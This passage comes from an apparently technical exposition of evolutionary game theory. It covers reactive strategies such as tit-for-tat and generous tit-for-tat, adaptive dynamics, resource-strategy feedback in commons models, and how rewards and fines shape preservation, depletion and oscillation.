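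As long as players make mistakes, selection pushes forgiveness up towards this limit, since forgiving players lose less to retaliation. When p is 0.99, the cooperation rate is 91% at q = 0.1 and 98% at q = 0.4. Sigmund uses the name GTFT only for the strategy at the limit, (1, 1 − c/b). Without mistakes, all strategies (1, q) earn the same from one another, so a population can drift past the limit. A later section discusses the consequences.

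Forgiveness also has a limit under other payoffs. The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies*, which cover Nowak and Sigmund's papers of 1990 and 1992, give the best level of forgiveness as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). The first limit keeps a single defection from being profitable, and the second does the same for constant defection. In the donation game both equal 1 − c/b. In Axelrod's tournament, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, they are 1/3 and 1/2, so the best level is 1/3.

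Another paper from 1990, *Stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma*, analyses all strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. It argues that probabilities describe biological players better than fixed rules do, because there is always some uncertainty or noise.

### Relationships that may end

So far the game has gone on for ever. If each round is followed by another only with probability w, the partner has only that chance of responding. An act of cooperation still costs c, but it now brings back wbr, so the condition becomes

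wr > c/b.

The limit on generosity also tightens, to q < 1 − c/(wb). The opening move affects cooperation too. If two players each cooperate on the first move with probability f and then use (p, q), their average cooperation rate is [(1 − w)f + wq]/(1 − wr), which is q/(1 − r) when w is 1.

Reciprocators also have a harder time overcoming rarity when relationships are short. A TFT player loses c to every ALLD partner in the first round and needs enough rounds with other TFT players to make up for it. According to Sigmund, TFT players do better than ALLD players only if their share of the population is above (1 − w)c/[w(b − c)]. The table gives these quantities for b = 2 and c = 1. Its third and fourth columns ignore mistakes.

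| Chance of another round, w | Average number of rounds | r must exceed | TFT's share among defectors must exceed | Cooperation between TFT players with 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 (impossible) | 100% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 67% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.63 | 25% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.56 | 11% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.51 | 1% | 66% |

Longer relationships make reciprocity easier to start and leave more room for forgiveness, but they also give TFT players more time to suffer from their mistakes. This may explain a result in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025). For most strategies in the study, cooperation's advantage grows steadily with w, but for reactive strategies that respond with certainty, such as TFT, cooperation does best when w is about 0.9.

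In Sigmund's equations, the probability f of opening with cooperation rises along with p and q if wbr is greater than c, and all three fall if it is less. But f changes slowly when relationships are long, because a player opens only once and responds many times. With w = 0.9, p and q together change nine times as fast as f. A herder who will share a pasture for a long time can therefore gain much less from a better first move than from a better response.

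### Populations with many strategies

Adaptive dynamics assumes that everyone has the same p and q. Real populations are mixed, and a few responsive players may give others a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting. Nowak and Sigmund tested this in a 1992 simulation of 100 strategies, each with randomly chosen p and q. After every generation, each strategy's share of the population became equal to its share of the total payoff.

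In Sigmund's account of such simulations, usually only the three initial strategies closest to ALLD, TFT and GTFT matter. The ALLD-like strategy takes over first because it can exploit many indiscriminate cooperators. Once those cooperators are gone, defectors mostly meet one another and earn little. The few TFT-like players then multiply, because they lose almost nothing to defectors and do well with one another. Once they are common, the population is in the cooperation-rewarding zone, and the more forgiving GTFT-like strategy replaces them.

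The forgiving strategy could not have displaced the defectors by itself. In an infinitely repeated game with b = 2 and c = 1, players with (1, 0.3) do better than ALLD players only if they make up more than 43% of the population. Players with (1, 0.01) need to make up only about 1%.

This succession is common but not guaranteed. When the exercise is repeated in the lecture notes with 225 evenly spaced strategies, increasingly forgiving strategies replace one another until forgiveness reaches its limit. With other payoffs or other sets of strategies, several strategies may coexist, or TFT may fail to displace ALLD. If the available strategy closest to the ideal one is too forgiving, defectors return and the succession starts over. In *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nowak and Sigmund had already found stable mixtures, multiple equilibria and heteroclinic cycles among strategies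 that depend only on the last move.

Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014), in *Reactive Strategies*, found that whether GTFT wins also depends on how many strategies are available and which version of the replicator equation is used. GTFT wins only if there aren't too many strategies, and defection wins otherwise. The 1992 result is therefore better evidence that reciprocators can help forgiving players win than that they usually do.

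More recent work replaces copying with learning. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 players with b = 2c, who started at random points in the square. At every step, each player changed its p and q in the direction that raised its average payoff fastest. As before, cooperating more raises a player's payoff only against partners whose responsiveness is above c/b.

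In all the simulations, the players first stopped forgiving, and q fell almost to zero. When all the players learned at the same rate, they had by then lost so much of their responsiveness that the population moved to ALLD. When the rates varied, some slow learners still had a high p at that point, which made reciprocity advantageous for the others. The population then moved to TFT and on towards GTFT, with q close to one half.

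The difference also affects recovery. GTFT exactly at the limit has r = c/b, so a small increase in forgiveness moves the population out of the zone where cooperation is rewarded. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population with uniform learning rates can't return after such a disturbance. In simulations with random disturbances, populations with varied rates returned to near-certain reciprocity in all 500 runs, while populations with uniform rates did so in none of another 500.

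Learners with the same learning rate also reached a GTFT-like state when the learning process included a little random noise, so varied learning rates are not essential. Either way, cooperation requires some highly responsive players to remain when everyone else has stopped forgiving. Adaptive dynamics has no such diversity, so it leaves out this route.

### Remembering one's own move as well

Reactive players ignore their own last move, and *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) examines how this affects cooperation. It models populations of 100 players who make mistakes 1% of the time. Successful strategies spread, and new ones occasionally appear. If players can use only ALLC, ALLD, TFT and the opposite of TFT, ALLD is the most common strategy whatever the cost of cooperating. With c = 0.6b and moderate selection, ALLD prevails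 62% of the time and TFT 27%. Allowing probabilities between 0 and 1 increases cooperation when c is low, because players can then forgive. When c is high, it slightly reduces cooperation, because the TFT-like mutants who can displace defectors appear less often. Players who also remember their own last move generally cooperate more, largely because they can use win-stay, lose-shift. Under weak selection, a variant of that strategy has the greatest advantage when c is below about 0.45b, whereas among reactive strategies a forgiving one does so only when c is below about 0.25b.

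## When the strategy and the resource change together

Neighbours who respond to each other can sustain restraint if each herder gains more from the restraint they get in return than they lose by holding back. On a real pasture, restraint may be worth a lot to a neighbour when the grass is thick and much less when the ground is nearly bare, and the state of the grass depends on how often both herders hold back. Mandal and colleagues model both effects together. In their model, the population moves in small steps across the square of reactive strategies while the resource recovers or declines.

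### Three equations

In the donation game version, cooperation gives the partner b0 when the resource is depleted and b1 when it is full. In between, the benefit is

b(n) = b0 + (b1 − b0)n.

The cost c is the same at every n, and b1 > b0 > c. Defection is therefore the dominant move in any single encounter, whatever the state of the resource. The strategy follows the adaptive dynamics of the previous section, dp/dt = qK and dq/dt = (1 − p)K, with b(n) in place of a fixed b:

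K = [b(n)r − c]/[(1 − r)(1 − r²)].

The resource follows the equation from the one-shot model, with the long-run cooperation rate C = q/(1 − r) in place of the share of cooperators:

dn/dt = εn(1 − n)[θC − (1 − C)].

Here ε is the speed of the resource relative to the speed at which strategies evolve. Mandal and colleagues mostly set θ = 1, so an act of restraint restores as much as an act of overuse destroys. The last bracket then equals (p + q − 1)/(1 − r), and the resource grows whenever p + q is above 1, which means players cooperate more than half the time. On the square, p + q = 1 is the diagonal from the top left corner down to TFT.

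The equations form a self-reinforcing loop. When the resource improves, b(n) rises, and the responsiveness needed to make cooperation worthwhile, c/b(n), falls. With c = 1, b0 = 1.5 and b1 = 3, a herder gains from holding back only if the neighbour's responsiveness is above 0.67 on a bare pasture, but above 0.33 on a full one. More restraint then thickens the grass further. Likewise, when the grass thins, the threshold rises, and less restraint thins the grass further.

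The resource affects the strategies only through K, which multiplies both strategy equations. It can speed up, stop or reverse the population's movement along its circular arc around TFT, but it can't move the population off that arc. The distance from TFT therefore stays constant even while the resource changes, and the population's fate depends on that distance, its position along the arc and the resource stock.

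### Where a population can end

Most endpoints lie on the edges of the square. LaPorte and colleagues call an edge point saturated if selection there doesn't push the population back inside. Paths from the interior can end at such points.

Full preservation ends on the right-hand edge, where p = 1. Players there always return cooperation, so in the long run they cooperate all the time and the resource fills up. Their responsiveness is 1 − q, and selection keeps p at 1 if b1(1 − q) > c. The endpoints are therefore

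p = 1, 0 < q < 1 − c/b1, n = 1.

This is the previous section's limit on forgiveness, with the benefit set to its value when the resource is full. If that benefit is b1 = 3, a population can forgive up to two thirds of defections and still keep the resource full.

The system can end fully depleted on the bottom edge, where q = 0. Players there never cooperate after a defection, so they end up always defecting. A player who tried cooperating would lose c and, with probability p, get b0 back, so selection keeps q at 0 if p < c/b0.

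A population can also deplete the resource while still cooperating some of the time. As on an unchanging pasture, it can settle on the line r = c/b0 if it cooperates less than half the time, that is, if p + q < 1. This low level of cooperation also keeps the resource depleted.

A partly depleted resource can persist only if the resource and the strategy both stop changing. The resource stops changing when p + q = 1, and the strategy when b(n)r = c. Some points satisfy both conditions, but when b1 > b0 they are all saddles. A saddle is an equilibrium that paths approach from some directions and leave in others, so a population almost never stays at one. Suppose the herders are at such a point and a wet year adds a little grass. The return on restraint, b(n)r, then slightly exceeds c, so p and q rise. The herders now hold back more than half the time, which adds more grass. A dry year would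 start the same process in reverse.

The donation game thus has no lasting intermediate state when b1 > b0. The paths that lead exactly into a saddle separate the starting points that end in preservation from those that end in depletion.

For general payoffs, Mandal and colleagues show that the interior equilibria are saddles if

(T0 − R0 + P0 − S0)/(R0 − P0) > (T1 − R1 + P1 − S1)/(R1 − P1).

Each side of the inequality is the sum of the two gains from defecting, divided by the value of mutual cooperation. Depletion and preservation are the only outcomes if defection is more tempting, relative to the value of cooperation, on a poor resource than on a rich one. In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 1. If the inequality is reversed, partial depletion or lasting swings become possible, even when defection dominates on both poor and rich resources. The next section covers those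 cases.

### How far from tit-for-tat is too far

A strategy's distance from TFT never changes, so most starting strategies can be classified by that distance without simulation. Cooperation is most rewarding when the resource is full and least rewarding when it is depleted, so checking those two extremes is enough.

Two limits follow from the previous section's reasoning about whole arcs. A population whose distance from TFT is less than (1 − c/b0)/√2 rises to full cooperation from any stock, because its responsiveness stays above c/b0 even where its arc crosses p + q = 1. A population whose distance is more than 1 − c/b1 loses all cooperation. The table gives the results for c = 1, b0 = 1.5, b1 = 3 and θ = 1.

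| Distance from TFT | Share of the square | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.24 | 4% | full preservation from any stock |
| 0.24 to 0.33 | 4% | full preservation, or full depletion with some cooperation left |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 26% | full preservation, or full depletion with no cooperation |
| above 0.67 | 65% | full depletion from any stock |

"Any stock" here means any n strictly between 0 and 1. The equation never moves a resource that starts at exactly 0 or 1.

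The top row shows the paper's main result applied to the donation game. Defection is the better move whether the pasture is bare or full, yet a population that starts close enough to TFT ends with a full pasture however little grass there is at first. If strategies were equally likely to start anywhere in the square, only one population in 23 would be that close, and almost two in three would lose the pasture even if it started nearly full. A larger b1 increases the number of populations that keep the pasture if it starts in good condition, but only a larger b0 increases the number that end with a full pasture whatever its starting condition.

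### One strategy, two pastures

Herders who start at (0.8, 0.3) are a distance of 0.36 from tit-for-tat, so the stock matters. Their responsiveness is 0.5, and they initially hold back 60% of the time.

On a good pasture with n = 0.9, the benefit of restraint is 2.85. Each act of restraint brings back half of that, about 1.43, at a cost of 1, so both p and q rise. The grass also improves, since the herders already hold back more than half the time. The population follows its arc up to the right-hand edge and stops near (1, 0.36), with full cooperation and a full pasture.

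On a poor pasture with n = 0.1, the benefit is 1.65 and each act of restraint brings back only 0.83, so p and q fall. The grass improves at first because the herders still hold back more than half the time. If ε = 1/2, n rises from 0.100 to about 0.102. Then the population crosses p + q = 1 near (0.75, 0.25), and the grass starts to thin. The herders end near (0.64, 0), where they always overuse the pasture, and n goes to 0.

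The two groups of herders differed only in the pasture they inherited. As in the one-shot model, early improvement predicted the outcome poorly. The reliable warning sign was that herders got back less from restraint than they gave up.

### Beyond the donation game

Mandal and colleagues claim more than the donation game shows. They find that for any prisoner's dilemma on the full resource, whatever game the players face on the depleted one, some strategies close to TFT lead to full preservation. The general endpoints explain why. On the right-hand edge, the condition becomes

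(1 − q)(R1 − S1) > T1 − R1.

This is the limit on forgiveness that keeps a single defection from being profitable, calculated with the payoffs for a full resource. Some small q satisfies it as long as R1 − S1 > T1 − R1, or equivalently 2R1 > T1 + S1.

Some prisoner's dilemmas don't satisfy that inequality, so two players who take turns exploiting each other earn more than two who always cooperate. Populations near TFT then settle at a mixed strategy with p < 1 and p + q > 1. They cooperate more than half the time but not always. This is enough to fill the resource when θ = 1, so the claim still holds.

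The same reasoning gives p(T0 − P0) < P0 − S0 as the general condition for ending in depletion with q = 0. No p satisfies it if S0 > P0. One-shot players also need S0 > P0 to escape full depletion when defection dominates on the full resource. With reactive strategies, S0 > P0 removes the endpoints where nobody cooperates, though depletion with some cooperation may remain.

One-shot models can also preserve a resource fully, but under a different condition. In the model by Tilman and colleagues, a population of light users with the best possible stock is stable only if the first player to switch to heavy use would lose by it (T1 < R1). In a prisoner's dilemma T1 is greater than R1, so that state is never stable. Reciprocity replaces T1 < R1 with a condition that a prisoner's dilemma can meet, because the partner's response lowers the defector's payoff.

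### Taking reciprocity away

The repeated model also replaces replicator dynamics with adaptive dynamics, so the difference in results might come from the new model of selection rather than from reciprocity. Mandal and colleagues test this by restricting players to strategies with p = q = x. These players cooperate with probability x whatever their partner did, so the game is still repeated but has no reciprocity.

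A mutant who cooperates with probability x′ among residents who cooperate with probability x then earns

P + (T − P)x − (P − S)x′ + (R − S − T + P)xx′.

The population moves in the direction that raises this payoff, so its rate of change is the derivative with respect to x′:

dx/dt = (R − S − T + P)x − (P − S) = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P).

This is the payoff of cooperators minus the payoff of defectors in a population where a share x cooperates. The replicator equation multiplies the same expression by x(1 − x), which is positive and so changes the speed but not the direction. The resource equation and the long-run outcomes are the same as in the 2016 model, except that, according to Mandal and colleagues, limit cycles replace the swings that approach a heteroclinic cycle.

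In the donation game, dx/dt is −c, so the pasture is lost as it is with one-shot players. Full preservation therefore comes from reciprocity, not from the method of modelling selection.

Letting p and q vary separately doesn't prevent depletion in such a population either, at least with b1 = 3. Every point on the diagonal from ALLD to ALLC is at least 0.71 from TFT, and all populations more than 0.67 from TFT end in depletion.

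### What the simulations add

Outside the donation game, the condition for equilibrium describes a curve rather than a straight line, and the distances in the table no longer apply. Mandal and colleagues therefore simulated the equations from starting points across the square.

They first fixed the payoffs on the full resource as a prisoner's dilemma, with T1 − R1 = 0.5, P1 − S1 = 0.6 and R1 − P1 = 1.2. They then varied the payoffs on the depleted resource over twelve types of game and started each run with the resource at n = 0.2. For some payoffs, the resource ended at one of two levels depending on the initial strategy. For others, its final level changed smoothly with the payoffs. For the rest, the final levels looked irregular because the runs had settled into limit cycles.

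They then fixed the payoffs on the depleted resource as well and compared starting stocks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Populations that evolved towards GTFT-like strategies sustained the resource from all three starting stocks. Such a population can forgive up to 72% of defections here, by the condition for the right-hand edge. The resource could also persist with strategies that forgive little when the starting stock was high enough.

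That second set of simulations is a fairly easy test of reciprocity, because it used R0 − T0 = 0.2 and S0 − P0 = 0.5, which make cooperation the dominant move on the depleted resource. One-shot players with these incentives would already avoid full depletion, so reciprocity only has to improve on partial depletion or swings. The results are weak evidence about a pasture where overuse always gives the higher payoff. The donation game table is more relevant to that case, and its results are less encouraging, since a large stock helps only populations that are already moderately close to TFT.

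### The speed of the resource

The speed ε doesn't appear in the conditions for the endpoints or the saddles, but it does affect which endpoint a population reaches from a given starting point. The next table gives the stock above which a population ends in full preservation, for two starting strategies with the same payoffs as before. Both have a responsiveness of 0.5 and are 0.36 from TFT. They differ only in how often players cooperate, which is 60% of the time with (0.8, 0.3) and 40% with (0.7, 0.2).

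| Speed of the resource, ε | Stock needed from (0.8, 0.3) | Stock needed from (0.7, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.70 |

A faster resource helps a population that begins by cooperating more than half the time, because the grass recovers before selection wears down the herders' restraint, and selection then favors restraint. The herders at (0.8, 0.3) who lost their pasture from n = 0.1 would have kept it with ε = 25. If the population begins below one half, a faster resource hurts it, because the grass thins before selection has had time to raise p and q. When the resource changes very fast, the initial stock hardly matters. The stock goes nearly to full or nearly to empty before the strategy has moved much, so from almost any initial stock, herders at (0.8, 0.3) keep their pasture and herders at (0.7, 0.2) lose theirs.

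Grass responds within a few years, while a strategy that spreads by rare mutants or slow imitation may take generations to change. If so, ε is large, and the initial rate of cooperation is a better predictor than the initial stock. The initial stock matters more when the resource changes slowly, as an old forest does, and users quickly copy successful strategies.

Other models show the same sensitivity. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Game-environment feedback dynamics for voluntary prisoner's dilemma games*, let one-shot players opt out of the game for a small fixed payoff. When nobody defects and players only choose between cooperating and opting out, the system can have a saddle between an outcome where everyone cooperates on a full resource and one where nobody cooperates and the resource is depleted. Varying how fast strategies and the resource change relative to each other did not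 move the saddle, but it changed the size of both basins.

Whether faster or slower feedback is better depends on the model. *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks* (2022) studies groups of four who contribute to a public good, and finds that slower feedback can enlarge the basin of full cooperation. In the donation game here, slower feedback enlarges the basin for players who start below one half and shrinks it for those who start above. A manager who could speed up a fishery's recovery would therefore need to know how the fishers currently behave to judge whether that is safe.

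### When restoring and degrading differ in strength

Setting θ = 1 is convenient, but overuse may well damage a pasture faster than restraint repairs it. Mandal and colleagues repeat the stability analysis for other values of θ and conclude that the results are qualitatively the same.

If the resource responds to the cooperation rate C, it grows when C is above 1/(1 + θ), which is equivalent to p + θq > 1. On the square, this boundary is still a line through the TFT corner, with a slope that depends on θ. Players with p = 1 and q > 0 cooperate all the time, so the resource fills at any θ, and players with q = 0 and p < 1 stop cooperating, so it empties at any θ.

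The value of θ can change the segment where the resource stays depleted although players sometimes cooperate. If θ = 2, a cooperation rate above one third is enough to restore the resource, which makes part of that segment unstable. In the example, doubling θ from 1 to 2 only slightly increases the distance from TFT within which preservation is certain, from 0.236 to 0.248. If θ is below 1, the distance remains 0.236. The two groups of herders who started at (0.8, 0.3) would end up where they did before if θ were 2 and ε were still 1/2.

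Mandal and colleagues also analyse a second version, in which the resource responds to p and q directly rather than to how often players cooperate. In this version, the resource grows only if p + q > 2/(1 + θ). This matches the condition in the first version when θ = 1, but for other values the two differ and the second gives odd results. If θ = 1/2, the sum must exceed 1.33, so the pasture of a population at (1, 0.1) would decline even though nobody ever overuses it. If θ = 2, the sum need only exceed 0.67, so the pasture of a population at (0.7, 0) would recover even though everybody always overuses it.

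The claim about strategies near TFT therefore fails in this version when θ is below 1. Populations with p = 1 keep a full resource only if q is above (1 − θ)/(1 + θ), which rules out the strategies closest to TFT. The version based on the cooperation rate is more reliable because a pasture responds to actual grazing, not to what herders would do in situations that never arise.

### What the model takes for granted

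The result assumes that players settle into their long-run cooperation rate while the resource stays practically constant, because a single value of n sets the payoffs for the whole relationship. If a round is an hour of fishing, this is a mild assumption. If a round is a grazing season, herders with r between 0.5 and 0.64 need five to seven years to settle. The grass would have to stay about the same for that long, yet still change as strategies evolve. A later section covers resources that change within one relationship.

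The model also assumes that relationships never end. If they may end, the condition wr > c/b from the previous section applies, with b(n) in place of b. With w = 0.9, the responsiveness needed on a bare pasture rises from 0.67 to 0.74, and the most forgiveness that a full pasture can support falls from 0.67 to 0.63. The region around TFT that guarantees preservation shrinks. With payoffs this low, it vanishes if w is below c/b0, or two thirds, because no player can be responsive enough to make restraint worthwhile on a bare pasture.

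Adaptive dynamics assumes a uniform population and small mutations, which together keep the population on one arc at a fixed distance from TFT. A few newcomers with very different strategies could move the population closer to TFT or farther from it. Mandal and colleagues leave open whether the population would always stay uniform, or whether selection could split it into groups with different strategies while the resource changes.

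Some of the endpoints can still change, even without large mutations. The herders who ended near (0.64, 0) all overuse the pasture in every season, as would herders with any other p and q = 0. These strategies all earn the same against one another, so selection doesn't oppose small changes in p, and p can drift by chance. If it drifts above 0.76, the population is within 0.24 of TFT. Selection then favors even the slightest tendency to forgive, and the herders return to full cooperation. The pasture recovers too, because n gets very close to 0 but never reaches it. But p may also drift down to 0, and a return to cooperation then requires a much longer run of chance increases in p.

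## Rewards, fines and the onset of lasting oscillations

In the donation game with b1 > b0, herders who respond to each other end up with either a full pasture or a bare one, depending largely on how close to TFT they start. An outside institution, such as a village council or a fisheries agency, can change the odds by rewarding restraint or fining overuse. When Mandal and colleagues add such an institution to their model, strong enough incentives rule out a bare pasture, but they can also make the herders' behavior and the amount of grass oscillate indefinitely.

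### The two gains from defecting

Three differences between payoffs are enough to describe any of these games:

- α = R − P, the value of mutual cooperation compared with mutual defection
- β = P − S, the gain from defecting against a defector
- γ = T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator

In the plain donation game β and γ both equal c, and α equals b − c.

A player who cooperates once more gives up β if the partner defects in that round and γ if the partner cooperates. In return, the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round goes up by r. That cooperation is worth T − P, or α + γ, to a player who defects in the next round, and R − S, or α + β, to one who cooperates. In a population with cooperation rate C, more cooperation therefore pays if

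r[(1 − C)(α + γ) + C(α + β)] > (1 − C)β + Cγ.

The factor K, which moves p and q along their arc, is the left side of the condition minus the right side, divided by (1 − r)(1 − r²). In the donation game, the condition simplifies to br > c.

The institution rewards a player who cooperates against a defector and fines a player who defects against a cooperator. It does nothing when both players make the same move.

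| | Neighbour restrains | Neighbour overuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Herder restrains** | b − c | −c + reward |
| **Herder overuses** | b − fine | 0 |

The reward lowers β to c − reward, and the fine lowers γ to c − fine. The reward and the fine can each differ between a depleted and a full resource, and they vary linearly with n between those two states, like the other payoffs.

### Which incentives keep the pasture from emptying

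Suppose all the herders overuse a depleted pasture and never respond to restraint. A herder who holds back pays c and gets only the reward, so restraint is worthwhile only if the reward on a depleted pasture is greater than c. A fine can't replace the reward, because only overusers who meet the restrained herder are fined, and overusers mostly meet one another. Mandal and colleagues accordingly find that a reward above c in the depleted state is necessary to prevent full depletion from every starting strategy.

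It isn't sufficient. The next table shows what happens on a depleted pasture with b0 = 1.5, c = 1 and θ = 1.

| Reward | Fine | Where a population can get stuck on a bare pasture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | at constant defection, whatever p is |
| 1.2 | 0 | at strategies such as (0.17, 0.17) |
| 1.2 | 2 | at constant defection, if p is above 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | nowhere |
| 2.6 | 0 | nowhere |

In the second row, the first herders to hold back gain 0.2 each. As restraint spreads, they meet fewer overusers and so collect fewer rewards, while a herder whose neighbour holds back still gains 1 by overusing. If herders ignore their partners' moves, cooperation stops rising at 17%, but the pasture needs more than 50% to recover.

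At a cooperation rate of 50%, more cooperation pays if

r(2b0 − total) > 2c − total,

where the total is the reward plus the fine. Players who ignore their partners have r = 0 and need a total above 2c. Contrarian players, who cooperate more readily after a defection than after cooperation, have a negative r and need a larger total, because their partners answer restraint with overuse. For the most extreme contrarians, with r = −1, the total must exceed b0 + c. This case matters even if nobody starts out contrarian. Every arc more than 0.71 from TFT passes through strategies with a negative r, so a population on its way up from constant defection may have to cross them.

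The third row shows that a fine can be too large. A herder who holds back once against an overusing neighbour earns 0.2. If the neighbour responds with restraint, the herder has by then gone back to overusing, and gains 1.5 but pays a fine of 2, a net loss of 0.5. If the neighbour responds more than 40% of the time, the expected loss exceeds the 0.2, so nobody holds back first. The fine therefore discourages restraint towards responsive neighbours, who would otherwise be the best partners for restarting cooperation. To prevent this, the fine must be less than the reward plus b0 − c.

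Full depletion is therefore impossible from any start if the reward and the fine in the depleted state satisfy

reward + fine > b0 + c and fine < reward + b0 − c.

Together these conditions imply that the reward is greater than c. Mandal and colleagues say that the conditions make cooperation dominant on the depleted resource, which is true if the fine is also greater than c. The last row of the table meets both conditions with no fine, but overuse is still the better reply to a neighbour who holds back. Mandal and colleagues also find that some combinations outside these limits, with fines larger than rewards, prevent full depletion.

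In their discussion, they predict that moderate sanctions will work best in real commons because harsh ones might make partners withdraw. Their model doesn't let players withdraw, but the trap in the third row is a reason for moderation that follows from it.

### Incentives on a full pasture

Keeping the pasture from emptying isn't the same as filling it. A population that always returns cooperation, with p = 1, keeps a full resource if its forgiveness satisfies

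q < 1 − (c − fine)/(b1 − reward),

where the reward and the fine are now those for a full resource. With b1 = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 0.67 without incentives. A fine of 0.5 raises it to 0.83, because cheating a cooperator brings in less. A reward of 0.5 lowers it to 0.60. Someone who has cheated and then goes back to cooperating collects the reward while the partner retaliates, so retaliation hurts less.

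Rewards therefore help most when the resource is depleted and somebody has to be the first to hold back, while fines help most when it is full and somebody might be the first to cheat. If the fine on a full resource equals c, cheating a cooperator gains nothing, and the limit on forgiveness disappears. In simulations by Mandal and colleagues, every starting strategy led to a full resource when this fine was combined with strong incentives in scarcity.

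### Who pays for enforcement

The institution in this model is outside the game, and players pay nothing to maintain it. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the second-order free-rider problem, in which people benefit from a system of rewards and fines without helping to pay for it. As a next step, they suggest letting players choose whether to contribute.

Whenever one player cooperates and the other defects, the institution pays one reward and collects one fine. If the fine is at least as large as the reward, the fines cover the rewards, and only the cost of monitoring the herders remains. A reward of 2.6 with no fine is much more expensive, because the institution pays out 2.6 in each such encounter, while the cooperating herder's restraint produces a net benefit of only 0.5. If the herders had to fund the rewards themselves, they would be better off with a bare pasture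 than with a long run of these encounters.

In *The paradigm of tax-reward and tax-punishment strategies* (2024), a tax on the users of a public resource funds either rewards for those who follow the rules or penalties for those who don't. With rewards, the outcome depends on the tax revenue and the resource's natural growth rate.

### Why other models favour punishment

The finding that a reward is necessary when the resource is scarce seems to contradict an earlier paper, *Preventing the tragedy of the commons through punishment of over-consumers* (Kareva, Morin and Karev, 2012), which concluded that rewards for restraint can't prevent the tragedy without some punishment. The consumers in that paper don't play a repeated game. Each consumes at a fixed rate, and at a rate of 1 it restores as much as it takes. Consuming more makes it reproduce faster, while the institution adds to or subtracts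 from its growth according to that consumer's rate.

Selection then favours greater consumption wherever one more unit adds more growth than the extra penalty removes. A scheme that only rewards consumption rates below 1 has no effect on those above it, so heavy consumers keep spreading. A mild penalty that levels off as consumption rises deters moderate over-consumers but lets extreme ones in. In one of the paper's examples, consumers with a rate of 0.25 coexist with, and in effect support, others with a rate of 3. A penalty that rises with the cube of the excess keeps extreme consumers out, and the severity needed depends on how many heavy consumers there are at the start.

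*Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) models fines without rewards. Every user may take a legal share of a regrowing stock, violators take more, and inspectors catch and fine a violator with some probability. As the stock shrinks, so do the legal share and the gain from exceeding it, but the fine stays the same. Even a small expected fine therefore exceeds the gain from violating once the stock is low enough.

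In the main examples, law-abiding users together harvest half the stock per unit of time, and violators would harvest three quarters. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

| Regrowth rate | Expected fine | Users who obey | Stock, as a share of its natural ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | all | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | all | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 84% | 10% |
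| 0.6 | 0.001 | 61% | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | none | 25% |

A fine affects whether people obey a quota, but it can't correct a quota that is too high. In the first row everyone obeys and the stock still vanishes, because the legal share is more than the stock can replace. In the last row everyone breaks the rules, but the stock regrows fast enough to make up for it.

Much of the disagreement over rewards comes from different rules about who pays the fine. In Chen and Szolnoki's model, inspectors fine any violator they catch. In the model by Mandal and colleagues, a defector is fined only if the partner cooperated, so when two players both overuse a bare pasture, neither is fined. If both were fined, mutual defection would yield minus the fine instead of 0, and the fine would lower β and γ by the same amount. A fine above c on a depleted resource would then make cooperation dominant without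 any reward. Rewards are therefore necessary only because mutual defectors aren't fined, and this result wouldn't carry over to a fishery where inspectors check every boat.

### When a population circles an equilibrium

Incentives can also create equilibria at which the resource is partly depleted and populations no longer simply move away. With θ = 1 the resource stands still when players cooperate half the time. At that rate, the strategy stands still too if

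r = (β + γ)/(2α + β + γ).

This is how responsive players must be for restraint to do as well as defecting. It increases with (β + γ)/α, the sum of the two gains from defecting divided by the value of mutual cooperation. In the donation game of the previous section, with b1 > b0, this ratio is smaller on a full pasture, so extra grass favours restraint and the equilibria are saddles.

The direction reverses if

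(β0 + γ0)/α0 < (β1 + γ1)/α1,

which means that defection is less tempting, relative to what cooperation is worth, when the resource is scarce. A little extra grass then raises the responsiveness that restraint requires. The herders become less cooperative, and the grass thins again. A population near such an equilibrium can circle it.

An institution can bring this about by acting only when the resource is scarce. With b0 = 1.5, b1 = 3 and c = 1, the ratio is 4 on a bare pasture and 1 on a full one. A reward and a fine that add up to more than 1.5 on the bare pasture push its ratio below 1. Ruling out full depletion by the conditions above takes a larger total, 2.5. Incentives that meet those conditions always create equilibria that a population can circle, as long as defection remains the better move on a full pasture. Some populations can then partly deplete the pasture or oscillate, while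 those close to TFT still preserve it fully.

### One lap of a cycle

The plain donation game can also oscillate without any institution if restraint benefits a neighbour more when grass is scarce. Take b0 = 3, b1 = 1.5 and c = 1. One equilibrium is the strategy (0.75, 0.25) at n = 0.67, where b(n) is 2 and r is 0.5. If the resource changes at speed ε = 1, a population that starts with this strategy on a slightly thinner pasture, at n = 0.62, goes through four phases.

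| Phase | Stock | Cooperation rate | Mutants that invade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | rises from 0.62 to 0.69 | rises from 50% to 59% | slightly higher p and q |
| Complacency | rises from 0.69 to 0.74 | falls from 59% to 50% | slightly lower p and q |
| Decline | falls from 0.74 to 0.69 | falls from 50% to 41% | slightly lower p and q |
| Repair | falls from 0.69 to 0.62 | rises from 41% to 50% | slightly higher p and q |

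During recovery, a herder who holds back gains slightly more than they give up, so mutants who cooperate more replace the residents, and the strategy rises to (0.80, 0.29). The grass thickens because the herders hold back more than half the time. At n = 0.69, the benefit has fallen so far that the gain from holding back only equals the loss.

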